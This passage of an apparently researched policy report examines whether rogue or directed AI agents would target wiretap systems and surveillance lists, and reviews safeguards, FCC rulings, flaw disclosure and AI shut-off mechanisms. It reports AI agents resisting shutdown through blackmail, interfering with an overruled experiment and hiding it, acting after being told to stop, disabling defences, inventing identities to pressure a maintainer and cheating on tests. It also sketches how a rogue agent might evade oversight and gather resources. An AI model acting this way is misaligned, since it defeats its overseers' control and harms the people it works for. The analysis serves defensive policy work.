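None of the break-ins by AI agents described above is reported to have reached a wiretap function, a list of surveillance targets or a police request portal. They involved export permits, benefits, health statistics and company records. The one that came closest to a surveillance system was a breach at the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies, which The New York Times reported on 24 November. Wright says the attackers apparently used Artex and that the breach exposed some unclassified information. Unclassified networks can hold surveillance records, as the FBI's did, but nothing made public about this breach, including Wright's account, is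 evidence that the breached networks held any.

People may also have used AI in an intrusion that did reach such a system. In its notice to Congress about the February breach, the FBI described the intruders' techniques as sophisticated, which would fit either skilled people or people with good AI tools. The breach came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any AI the attackers used was probably weaker.

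The lack of a reported case among these incidents is only mildly reassuring. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but doubts that it will fundamentally change their goals. Foreign intelligence services already wanted to know whom the police were watching. Agents that can take over a defended network alone have existed for less than a year. The Salt Typhoon hackers were inside the largest American carriers for longer than that before anyone noticed, so an agent that reached a carrier's target list in the summer of 2026 might well still be undiscovered.

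## Would a rogue agent have special reason to seek these systems out?

A rogue agent would have needs of its own, unlike one that a spy service directs. Nobody has publicly identified a rogue agent that keeps itself running, so any account of those needs is partly guesswork, but forecasts and a growing number of incidents give some idea of them.

In March 2026, a group of researchers described what they called highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These would be AI systems that could plan a hacking campaign against well-defended networks and run it unsupervised for weeks or months. To qualify, a system would have to at least match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with a budget of up to $1 million, which is roughly what a large ransomware gang can manage.

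They expected governments to build such agents first, and criminals to get them as costs fell. They thought an operator could then lose control of an agent if it followed aims that differed from the operator's, if an enemy took it over, or if several agents interacted in ways nobody had planned. They considered loss of control unlikely with early versions, because an agent without an operator would have to support itself, stick to its own aims and survive attempts to shut it down.

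A rogue agent would need computers to run on, a way for its copies to work together, money or computing power to keep going, a way to avoid discovery and shutdown, and the ability to adapt when defences change. A directed agent can leave some of this to the people who run it.

### Has progress overtaken the forecast?

The researchers guessed that these agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They based this on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. They assumed that an agent would need a horizon of a month's work, or about 192 hours.

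For software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 192 hours in late 2028, after 4.9 doublings. For hacking, the horizon was only 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and had been doubling about every eight months, so it would reach 192 hours in spring 2030, after 7.2 doublings.

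Progress has since sped up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking and, using results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, 4.2 months for software. At those rates, the same calculation gives spring 2028 for hacking and late summer 2027 for software. These dates are rough, partly because the newer rates describe tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time. They may also be too late, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat AISI's faster trend.

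Time horizons then became hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Only the last figure exceeds the 192-hour threshold, and METR considered none of them robust. Just 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the set can hardly measure a horizon of a month.

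AI hacking skill seems to have passed the forecast or come close, since GPT-6 Astra and its successor reliably took over AISI's hardest test network. Much less is known about whether an agent could pay for its own computers and stay hidden for months. The researchers warned that the slowest-improving of these abilities would determine when such agents became feasible, and time horizons do not measure most of these abilities. A long campaign also includes steps an agent has only one chance to get right, and GPT-5.2's time horizon fell from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes when the required success rate was raised to 80%.

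A self-supporting agent therefore seems possible in 2027 or 2028, but nobody has demonstrated one. OpenAI is already preparing for part of the problem, and says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra need to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as attackers who use it.

### What agents have done without being asked

An agent that can break into a wiretap system may have no reason to. The best-known evidence about motive is Anthropic's June 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. Anthropic gave 16 leading models jobs in fictional companies, and some of them turned to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and threatened to expose an affair it had discovered in the company's email. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but that Claude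 models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in the same test.

A perfect score on one test does not show that the newer models would behave well everywhere. When Anthropic trained a model on situations much like the test, harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also discussed the values behind the right choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic.

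In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for new failures. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on a model, and the project's leader had overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the eleven other models sometimes interfered openly, but only one hid its interference, and only once. Lynch and colleagues advise caution about the rates because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

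In another simulation, GPT-5.5 found evidence that the founder it worked for was misleading his investors. In one run, it warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. An agent with that kind of motive might interfere with surveillance it thought was wrong, for example by warning a target it believed innocent. It would probably have to be working inside a carrier or police force already. Nobody seems to have tested this, and 3GPP's rule that interception must be undetectable by unauthorised AI should make the opportunity rare.

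Other agents broke rules to finish their work. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which agents did routine jobs in a simulated company, such as searching documents and managing backups. Nobody had told them to attack anything. When security controls blocked them, some agents exploited flaws in the company's systems, disabled its defences or smuggled out confidential data.

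Irregular identifies several contributing factors, including freedom to run any command, error messages that acted as bait, and agents urging each other on. The instructions also stressed urgency and initiative, and one agent's included "Do not take no for an answer!", so the results do not show how agents behave under more relaxed instructions. But companies write instructions like that because they make agents more successful at ordinary work.

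Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that led the models to dismiss signs that the systems were real. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

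The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident had much the same motive. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concludes that they were trying to complete the task. It counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting its code.

OpenAI likewise attributed the break-in at Hugging Face to attempts to complete evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is the closest recorded case to an AI agent gathering resources for their own sake.

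In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim uses, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right, because a model may break fewer rules overall but break them more often in one kind of situation.

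This evidence suggests that an agent is more likely to attack a lawful access system to complete a task than to ensure its own survival. Suppose a debt collector tells an agent to find a customer who has moved, and every legitimate source fails. An agent that will invent people to persuade a software maintainer might also pose as a police officer to persuade a phone company. Nobody has reported such a case. If one happened, the victim would be a single customer, and the agent would not be seeking wiretaps or surveillance lists.

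### Evading oversight and gathering resources

If an agent had lasting aims of its own, it would probably want to avoid shutdown and obtain computing power and money, whatever else it was after. The table compares how much each kind of lawful access would help with these goals. It lists the wiretap function separately from the records of who is under surveillance because they would be useful for different things.

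| Kind of lawful access | Help in evading oversight | Help in gathering resources | Do easier targets yield the same? | Main limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carrier's wiretap function | Calls and texts of investigators or an AI company's staff | Little, apart from login codes sent by text | Mostly: work email and chat | Cannot read encrypted apps |
| Records of who is under surveillance | Warning of an investigation | Only by selling them | No | Out of date within weeks or months |
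| A key to encrypted data | Private messages of anyone on the service | Passwords that people have sent each other | Partly: a hacked phone yields one person's messages | Hardly any such keys exist |
| Exploits for phones | Contents of a chosen person's phone | Money, especially cryptocurrency | Often: stolen passwords | Stop working once owners install updates |
| Forensic extraction tools | Contents of a seized phone | Little | Yes: exploits that work remotely | Someone must have the phone |
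| Data requests by a fake police officer | An individual's address and login records | Little | Often: data that has already leaked | Needs a police account and yields one person's data at a time |

A rogue agent could find an easier substitute for everything in the table except the surveillance records. Exploits are the table's best source of money, but criminals already use them for theft without advanced agents.

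### The case for special value

If a rogue agent rented servers under false names, police who became suspicious would ask the hosting company for the account's details. In the United States, a judge can forbid the company from telling its customer about the request, so the agent would see no sign of the investigation in its account. If the agent could read the company's file of police requests, it would know to move before anyone shut it down.

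The most useful records for this purpose are probably the request files of cloud and payment companies rather than a carrier's wiretap list, because a software agent depends on servers, email addresses and payment accounts and makes little use of the telephone except to register for other services. Chinese hackers reportedly went after records of this kind at Google in 2010, and the criminals who allegedly searched the US courts' accounts for news of their own case had a similar aim. The FBI's own records could be useful too. American pen register orders can cover internet traffic as well as phone calls, so an investigation of an agent might leave traces in a system like the one that intruders reached in February 2026.

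A rogue agent might also want these systems as a source of blackmail material. It can't sign a lease or plug in a server, but it could blackmail someone into doing so. A carrier's wiretap function would let it listen to almost anyone, including the politicians and executives who might decide whether to shut it down. It would not need to know in advance which of them had something to hide, because it could search the recordings.

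Blackmail is a dangerous way to stay hidden, though, since every victim learns that the blackmailer exists and may go to the police. It also doesn't require a wiretap. In Anthropic's experiment, the models found their blackmail material in company email. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case that also involved no wiretap. After a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

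An agent could also sell what it stole. A list of wiretapped numbers would be worth a lot to a drug cartel or a foreign intelligence service. But the buyer would have to believe that an anonymous seller's list was genuine, and each sale would create a witness. An agent that could break into a carrier's network could probably steal money more directly.

### Cheaper ways to the same ends

A rogue agent's most pressing need is probably computing power, which it could get from a stolen cloud account but not from a lawful access system. Axios reports that in the OpenAI incident, agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems.

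Even data centres may become less important. Anthropic says its experiments suggest small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. Models that small would be much less capable than Astra, but if the prediction is right, an agent could run on devices in millions of poorly protected homes.

One of the four Anthropic incidents shows that an agent's needs can be ordinary. To complete its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that did not require one. A wiretap function could have supplied some of the login codes that companies send by text. But criminals such as Lapsus$ have long obtained those codes by taking over victims' phone numbers, which is much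 easier than breaking into a carrier's interception equipment.

Governments also intend these systems to be among the most closely guarded in a carrier's network, though the record since Athens shows that many were not. Still, an intruder caught in one can expect more attention than a thief who steals a company's passwords, because the theft of a wiretap list brings in counterintelligence agencies. That attention is more dangerous for an agent that survives only as long as nobody is looking for it than for a spy service, which has a state to protect it from the consequences.

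A wiretap would also be of little help against the people best placed to stop an agent, who are usually its developers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that can block an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write down as they work. Both companies run these checks on their own systems, so an agent that tapped the staff's phones might hear people discussing an alert but could not cancel one. Much of the discussion would also take place on encrypted apps or in the office.

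This argument is weaker for an agent that no developer is watching. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks. An agent built on a downloadable model could run on computers that no AI company controls. Its only overseers would be police forces, hosting companies and security researchers, so police records would be more useful to it. An agent running inside an AI company has less reason to read those records, because it is more likely to be cut off from its computers by the company's security team than by a court order.

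### The police reply

Police could reasonably answer that lawful access might be how they catch such an agent. The agent has to rent or steal computers, register accounts and move money, and each of these leaves records at companies that comply with court orders. Subscriber details might show that one customer had opened fifty accounts, and a pen register could show which other machines a suspicious server was contacting. Investigators might also trace a rogue agent through its purchases. In Athens, they found a suspect through the purchase of the intruders' phones, although the intruders' software gave them no leads.

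This is a good argument for data requests and metadata collection, but a much weaker one for wiretaps on phone calls, since agents have little reason to telephone one another. It hardly supports exceptional access. A law that made WhatsApp give the authorities a key would not bind an agent that wrote its own encryption software, which any of the leading models could do.

American wiretap law may also be poorly suited to investigating a rogue agent. A judge can approve a wiretap only on probable cause that "an individual" is committing a listed crime, and it is unclear whether software that no person is directing would count as an individual. This might make little difference at first, because investigators would usually have to assume that a person was responsible, but it could matter more once they knew that no one was.

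There is no public case so far of police using lawful access to trace a rogue agent. The security teams at AISI and OpenAI detected their own agents in July 2026 after noticing unusual activity on their systems. Both organisations knew where their agents were running and could switch off the machines. Police would be more useful if an agent had moved to computers belonging to strangers in several countries. To trace it, they would need the same records that would be most useful for the agent to read.

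### An illustration of the added risk

A defender can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

added risk = chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm beyond what other targets would allow

Suppose a carrier has a wiretap function and a list of current targets, and wants to know how much these add to its risk from rogue agents over one year. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

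Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable rogue agent is at large during the year, and a 10% chance that such an agent would attack this carrier's interception systems. The chance of an attempt is then 2%. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and that a successful one would do $500 million of harm that the agent could not have done through easier targets. Most of that harm would come from exposing informants and ruining investigations. The added expected harm is 0.02 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $3 million a year.

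The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Number changed | Low value | High value | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 0.5% | 10% | $750,000 to $15 million |
| Chance of success | 10% | 90% | $1 million to $9 million |
| Extra harm | $1 million | $2 billion | $6,000 to $12 million |

Varying the extra harm changes the result by a factor of 2,000, compared with 20 for the chance of an attempt and 9 for the chance of success. The chance of an attempt can push the result slightly higher, but only the extra harm can reduce it to almost nothing. More capable agents would have a limited effect, because a 30% chance of success can at most roughly triple.

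The low value for extra harm would be about right if the agent only listened to calls it could have copied from ordinary routers, or if it looked at the list, found nothing about itself and left. The high value would be right only if the agent published the list or gave it to someone who would use it against informants. An agent that wanted only to survive would have little reason to do either, unless it was selling the list. The carrier's estimate therefore depends mostly on what the records contain and what the agent would do with them.

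The same formula gives a much higher result for directed agents. A foreign intelligence service that already wants the list might be 90% likely to try to get it in a given year. With the other numbers unchanged, the added risk rises from $3 million to $135 million, and the extra harm would probably be greater too, since the service has its own spies to protect. On these numbers, the carrier would have good reason to guard its list even if it were certain that no rogue agent would look for it.

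## What would reduce the risk?

Carriers can learn how to protect their wiretap functions and target lists from failures at other carriers. Those failures had different causes, so a safeguard that would have exposed the Athens intruders might have done little against Salt Typhoon.

### Safeguards for interception systems

Vodafone Greece had no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps running on its exchanges. The obvious remedy is for somebody outside the interception team to regularly check the running taps against the court orders themselves. The Athens software hid the tapped numbers from the exchange it ran on, so the auditor would also need logs from other equipment, stored where the exchange's administrators can't change them.

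Nobody seems to make this comparison for the United States as a whole. In 2015 Albert Gidari, a lawyer who had represented phone and internet companies, pointed out that four large carriers had reported about three times as many wiretaps for 2014 as the courts had. Much of the gap may come from different ways of counting, such as when one order covers several phones. But if the totals differ by thousands in an ordinary year, comparing them won't reveal a hundred illegal taps.

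The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into ordinary equipment and reached the interception systems from there, so separating the two was the protection those carriers most needed. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, written with Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises carriers to manage their equipment over a network physically separate from the one that carries customers' traffic. A carrier can't isolate its interception systems completely, because those systems have to copy calls from the network and send them to the police. Isolation also does little against insiders, as happened at Trenchant.

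CALEA requires one carrier employee to take part in starting each tap. Requiring two would hinder a corrupt insider or an intruder with one stolen password. In Athens, the intruders' software started taps without any employee, so requiring two would have helped only if the exchange itself had blocked taps that lacked both approvals.

Suppliers need better security too, since the intruders who reached the FBI's surveillance records used a vendor's infrastructure. Congress could extend CALEA's duties to the outside firms that carry out taps for carriers. Some carriers say they have tightened their contracts with suppliers, but a carrier can't tell from a contract whether hackers are already inside the supplier. Removing a distrusted company can also take years. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that the network of one of the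 three Chinese carriers appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though the routes don't show whether the carrier knew about the traffic.

Deleting records helps even when every other safeguard fails, because an intruder can't steal a list that no longer exists. The FBI could have limited its losses in February 2026 by moving the results of finished pen registers to storage with no network connection. It couldn't delete them all, since courts and defence lawyers may need them. Auditors need records too, but the full log that ETSI recommends is what a foreign intelligence service would like to read. Governments have usually wanted companies to keep more records. In the 1980s, at the Justice Department's request, the FCC extended the time that carriers had to keep billing records of long-distance calls from six months to eighteen.

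No carrier has published figures on how well these safeguards work. The case for them rests mostly on hindsight about a few failures, plus T-Mobile's success in spotting its intruders early.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

Five days before the Biden administration left office, the FCC tried to make basic security compulsory. Its *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) was a declaratory ruling, a statement of what the law already requires. Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that taps within their "switching premises" start only with lawful authority and an employee's involvement. The FCC reasoned that this duty also requires carriers to keep out anyone unauthorised, including hackers.

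The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to prevent unlawful interception without precautions such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, and that a carrier that left known flaws unfixed would probably be breaking the law. The precautions had to cover the whole company, because intruders can reach even a well-protected switch through an office computer or a supplier. The FCC also proposed rules requiring carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to certify every year that they had a security plan and were following it.

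Three trade groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC opposed them. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules, in an order with the same title.

The majority said the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules adopted after public comment, and that section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, not its entire network. It also followed courts that have defined interception as capturing communications while they are being sent. Because passwords and multifactor authentication also protect stored data, the majority concluded that the January ruling required more than section 105 allows.

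On that reading, section 105 would probably not cover the theft of a stored list of wiretap targets. Section 103 of CALEA seems to fit that theft better. It requires carriers to protect information about the government's surveillance when they carry out taps, and the FCC made it part of its own rules in 2006. The November order mentions both the requirement and the FCC's adoption of it, but the majority did not discuss whether the FCC could use either to make carriers guard their lists.

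The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it imposed the same duties on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, without telling any of them which flaws to fix first. Carr added that officials had warned him the ruling would discourage companies from cooperating with the government. That is plausible, since a company may share less about a break-in with an agency that could penalise it. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the three trade groups welcomed the reversal as a way for companies to stay agile.

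In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments to install security patches faster, review who has access to what, search harder for intruders and share more information. Most of the evidence that they were doing so came from the trade groups' own letter, in which the groups said that providers had taken such steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk".

Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*. She supported cooperation but thought "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-backed hackers, and she argued that the hack would not have happened if voluntary measures were enough. She had proposed that the two parties write clearer rules together after public comment, which would have answered the complaints about vagueness and haste, but the majority declined.

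The majority has a good case on procedure, and the words "switching premises" seem to limit section 105. It is less convincing on whether the ruling would have worked. The FCC itself acknowledged that the hackers used publicly known flaws, and fixing those was one of the ruling's main requirements.

American carriers therefore ended 2026 with no general duty under CALEA to take these precautions. The FCC has imposed similar duties elsewhere. SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports that participants in the national alert systems must now use strong passwords and firewalls and install patches promptly. As a result, a company may face stricter security requirements for its emergency alert system than for its wiretap system.

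Congress has been considering another voluntary approach. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, describes a bill from Mark Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, that would have a group from government and industry write best practices. Companies could choose to have independent assessors certify that they follow the practices. Cruz argues that rigid mandates quickly go out of date. But the group would have 18 months to write the practices, so they might not have appeared until March 2028 even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, 24 September 2026.

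That November, EPIC obtained CISA's suppressed 2022 report through a lawsuit. Gallagher quotes its warning that American networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". The warning makes it harder for carriers to argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack.

### Official advice to encrypt

In December 2024, while the carriers were still trying to remove the hackers, CISA (2024) told senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications", such as Signal, and added that the advice suited everyone. It also told people at high risk to assume that others could intercept or alter anything they sent from a phone. The law firm Cooley (2025) notes that network engineers were similarly advised to encrypt traffic end to end as far as possible.

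Encryption has the best evidence behind it of these safeguards. Officials said the hackers had not got into Signal or WhatsApp, even though the hackers controlled parts of the networks that carried the messages. More than 90% of web traffic was already encrypted, and EFF thinks the hack would have been much worse otherwise. However, encryption doesn't stop the carrier from seeing who contacted whom, protect a hacked phone, or keep a wiretap list secret.

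Encryption also defeats most of the lawful wiretaps that encounter it. The FBI helped write the advice to engineers, but in the same month one of its officials recommended "responsibly managed encryption" to the public. That is the FBI's term for encryption that lets a company give readable messages to police with a court order, which Signal can't do. In Britain, the NCSC had advised lawyers at high risk to turn on Apple's encrypted iCloud backups. That advice was gone from its website by March 2025, a few weeks after news broke of the government's order to Apple.

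A government could try to reserve strong encryption for its own officials, but they talk to relatives, journalists and donors, who would need it too. Key escrow is one proposed way to combine strong encryption with lawful access, but no scheme has yet been shown to keep the keys safe for that many users.

### Whether to disclose a flaw

An agency that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking. In the United States, officials from about ten agencies make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. They consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence or police work. If they keep the flaw secret, they are supposed to review the decision every year.

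US agencies can avoid the government's review of whether to disclose a software flaw when the seller's contract forbids disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten it had previously kept secret. It didn't say how many it was still keeping secret, so the figure doesn't show whether the review process favours disclosure.

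The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how often other people find the same one. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws each year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public reports of flaws in browsers and other software to estimate a rate of 15% to 20% a year. Over five years, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is about 25% at the RAND rate and 56% to 67% at the higher rates. The estimates may differ because professionals stockpile exploits for flaws that are harder to find.

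Both estimates predate AI models that can search whole programs for flaws. If many companies and governments run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Keeping a flaw secret would then do less to stop others from exploiting it, and leaving it unpatched would put users at greater risk. Agencies may still keep more of the flaws they find secret if the supply of exploits shrinks, as Matthew Green predicts, because each remaining exploit would be harder to replace.

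Disclosure helps only people who install the fix, and Coruna's known victims had not. WhatsApp's decision to require people with vulnerable iPhones to update may do more to protect against old exploits than any change in disclosure policy.

### Custody and the spyware trade

Disclosure rules don't stop anyone from stealing the exploits an agency keeps. After WikiLeaks published details of the CIA's hacking tools in 2017, an internal review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. Peter Williams later used a portable drive to take Trenchant's code.

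Governments could require contractors to have two people approve every copy, and to mark each copy so that investigators could trace a leak. Neither rule would be enough if a senior manager could overrule it. Trenchant's inquiry went wrong partly because the company put the thief in charge of the investigator, so contractors should also have to report a suspected leak to an outside body at once.

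Rules that require two people for sensitive work are harder to follow than to write. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the NSA announced that two people would have to be present for some sensitive work on its systems. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully implemented the rule.

Controls on spyware sales aim at companies that sell to governments. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, and in 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments misuse. In 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code of practice for governments the following year. Companies have also gone to court, and in October 2025 an American judge ordered NSO to stop targeting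 WhatsApp.

These measures have hurt particular companies more than the trade as a whole. Google found several surveillance companies using DarkSword from late 2025, and sanctions on Operation Zero can do little to stop its sales to the Russian government. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa, another spyware maker. Controls should still reduce the number of companies that hold dangerous exploits and could leak them, but nobody has measured by how much.

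### What AI changes for defenders

Some of these safeguards work only against intruders who stay for months. A monthly comparison of taps with court orders would probably have shortened the Athens operation considerably, but it would come too late against an agent sent only to copy the target list. Faster attacks make it more important to separate systems and delete records beforehand, and to have alarms that can cut off a connection before a person reads them.

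An AI monitor could watch for unusual behaviour day and night, but 3GPP's secrecy rules would require the carrier to authorise it specially. It might then have access to the list of surveillance targets, which would make the monitor itself worth attacking. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier points out that attackers can manipulate AI systems with deceptive input, and that it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem.

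Schneier is more hopeful about AI that finds flaws. He thinks it helps defenders more than attackers in the long run, because once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it again. But he is less confident that AI can write reliable patches, since a patch needs testing against everything else the software does. Large organisations also delay updates in case they break something. This is a particular problem for phone carriers, because their exchanges have to keep connecting calls and much of their equipment is old. Schneier expects attackers to turn to deceiving people as software improves, which would make careful checks on police requests more important.

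AI may also help programmers prove that software is correct. A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it found. Such work used to take a lot of human labor. For example, verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

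Engineers could try to prove that a wiretap system never starts a tap without two valid approvals. This property is well suited to proof because it is simple and the part of the system that checks approvals could be small. But the Athens intruders altered the exchange's software while it was running, and a proof about the original program would not apply to the altered one. A proof also would not stop someone who had stolen both approvers' passwords or who copied the list.

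### Shut-off mechanisms in AI systems and chips

Governments and AI companies face a similar choice about emergency access to AI itself. If an agent escapes its operator's control, somebody needs to be able to stop it. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Such a requirement adds fairly little risk, because a developer can usually switch off its own servers already. A remote power to stop or take over agents on customers' computers would be riskier, because a thief who obtained it could control many agents at once.

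The case for building a shut-off mechanism into AI chips is that it could work without the owner's cooperation. For example, the chips might have been smuggled to a country barred by US export rules, or a rogue agent might be running on rented machines whose owner doesn't respond. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require that advanced chips be able to verify their location, and some supporters of export controls also want remote shut-off.

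David Reber, chief security officer of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025) that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He distinguished them from tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there, and few foreign customers want hardware that the US government can turn off.

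Reber's argument is still sound as far as it goes. He cited the Clipper chip, but the Juniper affair is a better precedent because intruders took over that backdoor. Someone who took over a shut-off mechanism couldn't read messages with it, but could stop hospitals, banks and government offices from using the AI they depend on. A hostile state might want to do that before a war, while a rogue agent would probably rather disable the mechanism than use it.

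The location check in Cotton's bill is less dangerous than a remote shut-off, because someone who hijacked it could learn where chips were but couldn't stop them from working. A shut-off controlled only by the data centre's owner would also avoid much of Nvidia's objection, but it would be useless against an owner who wanted to keep the machines running.
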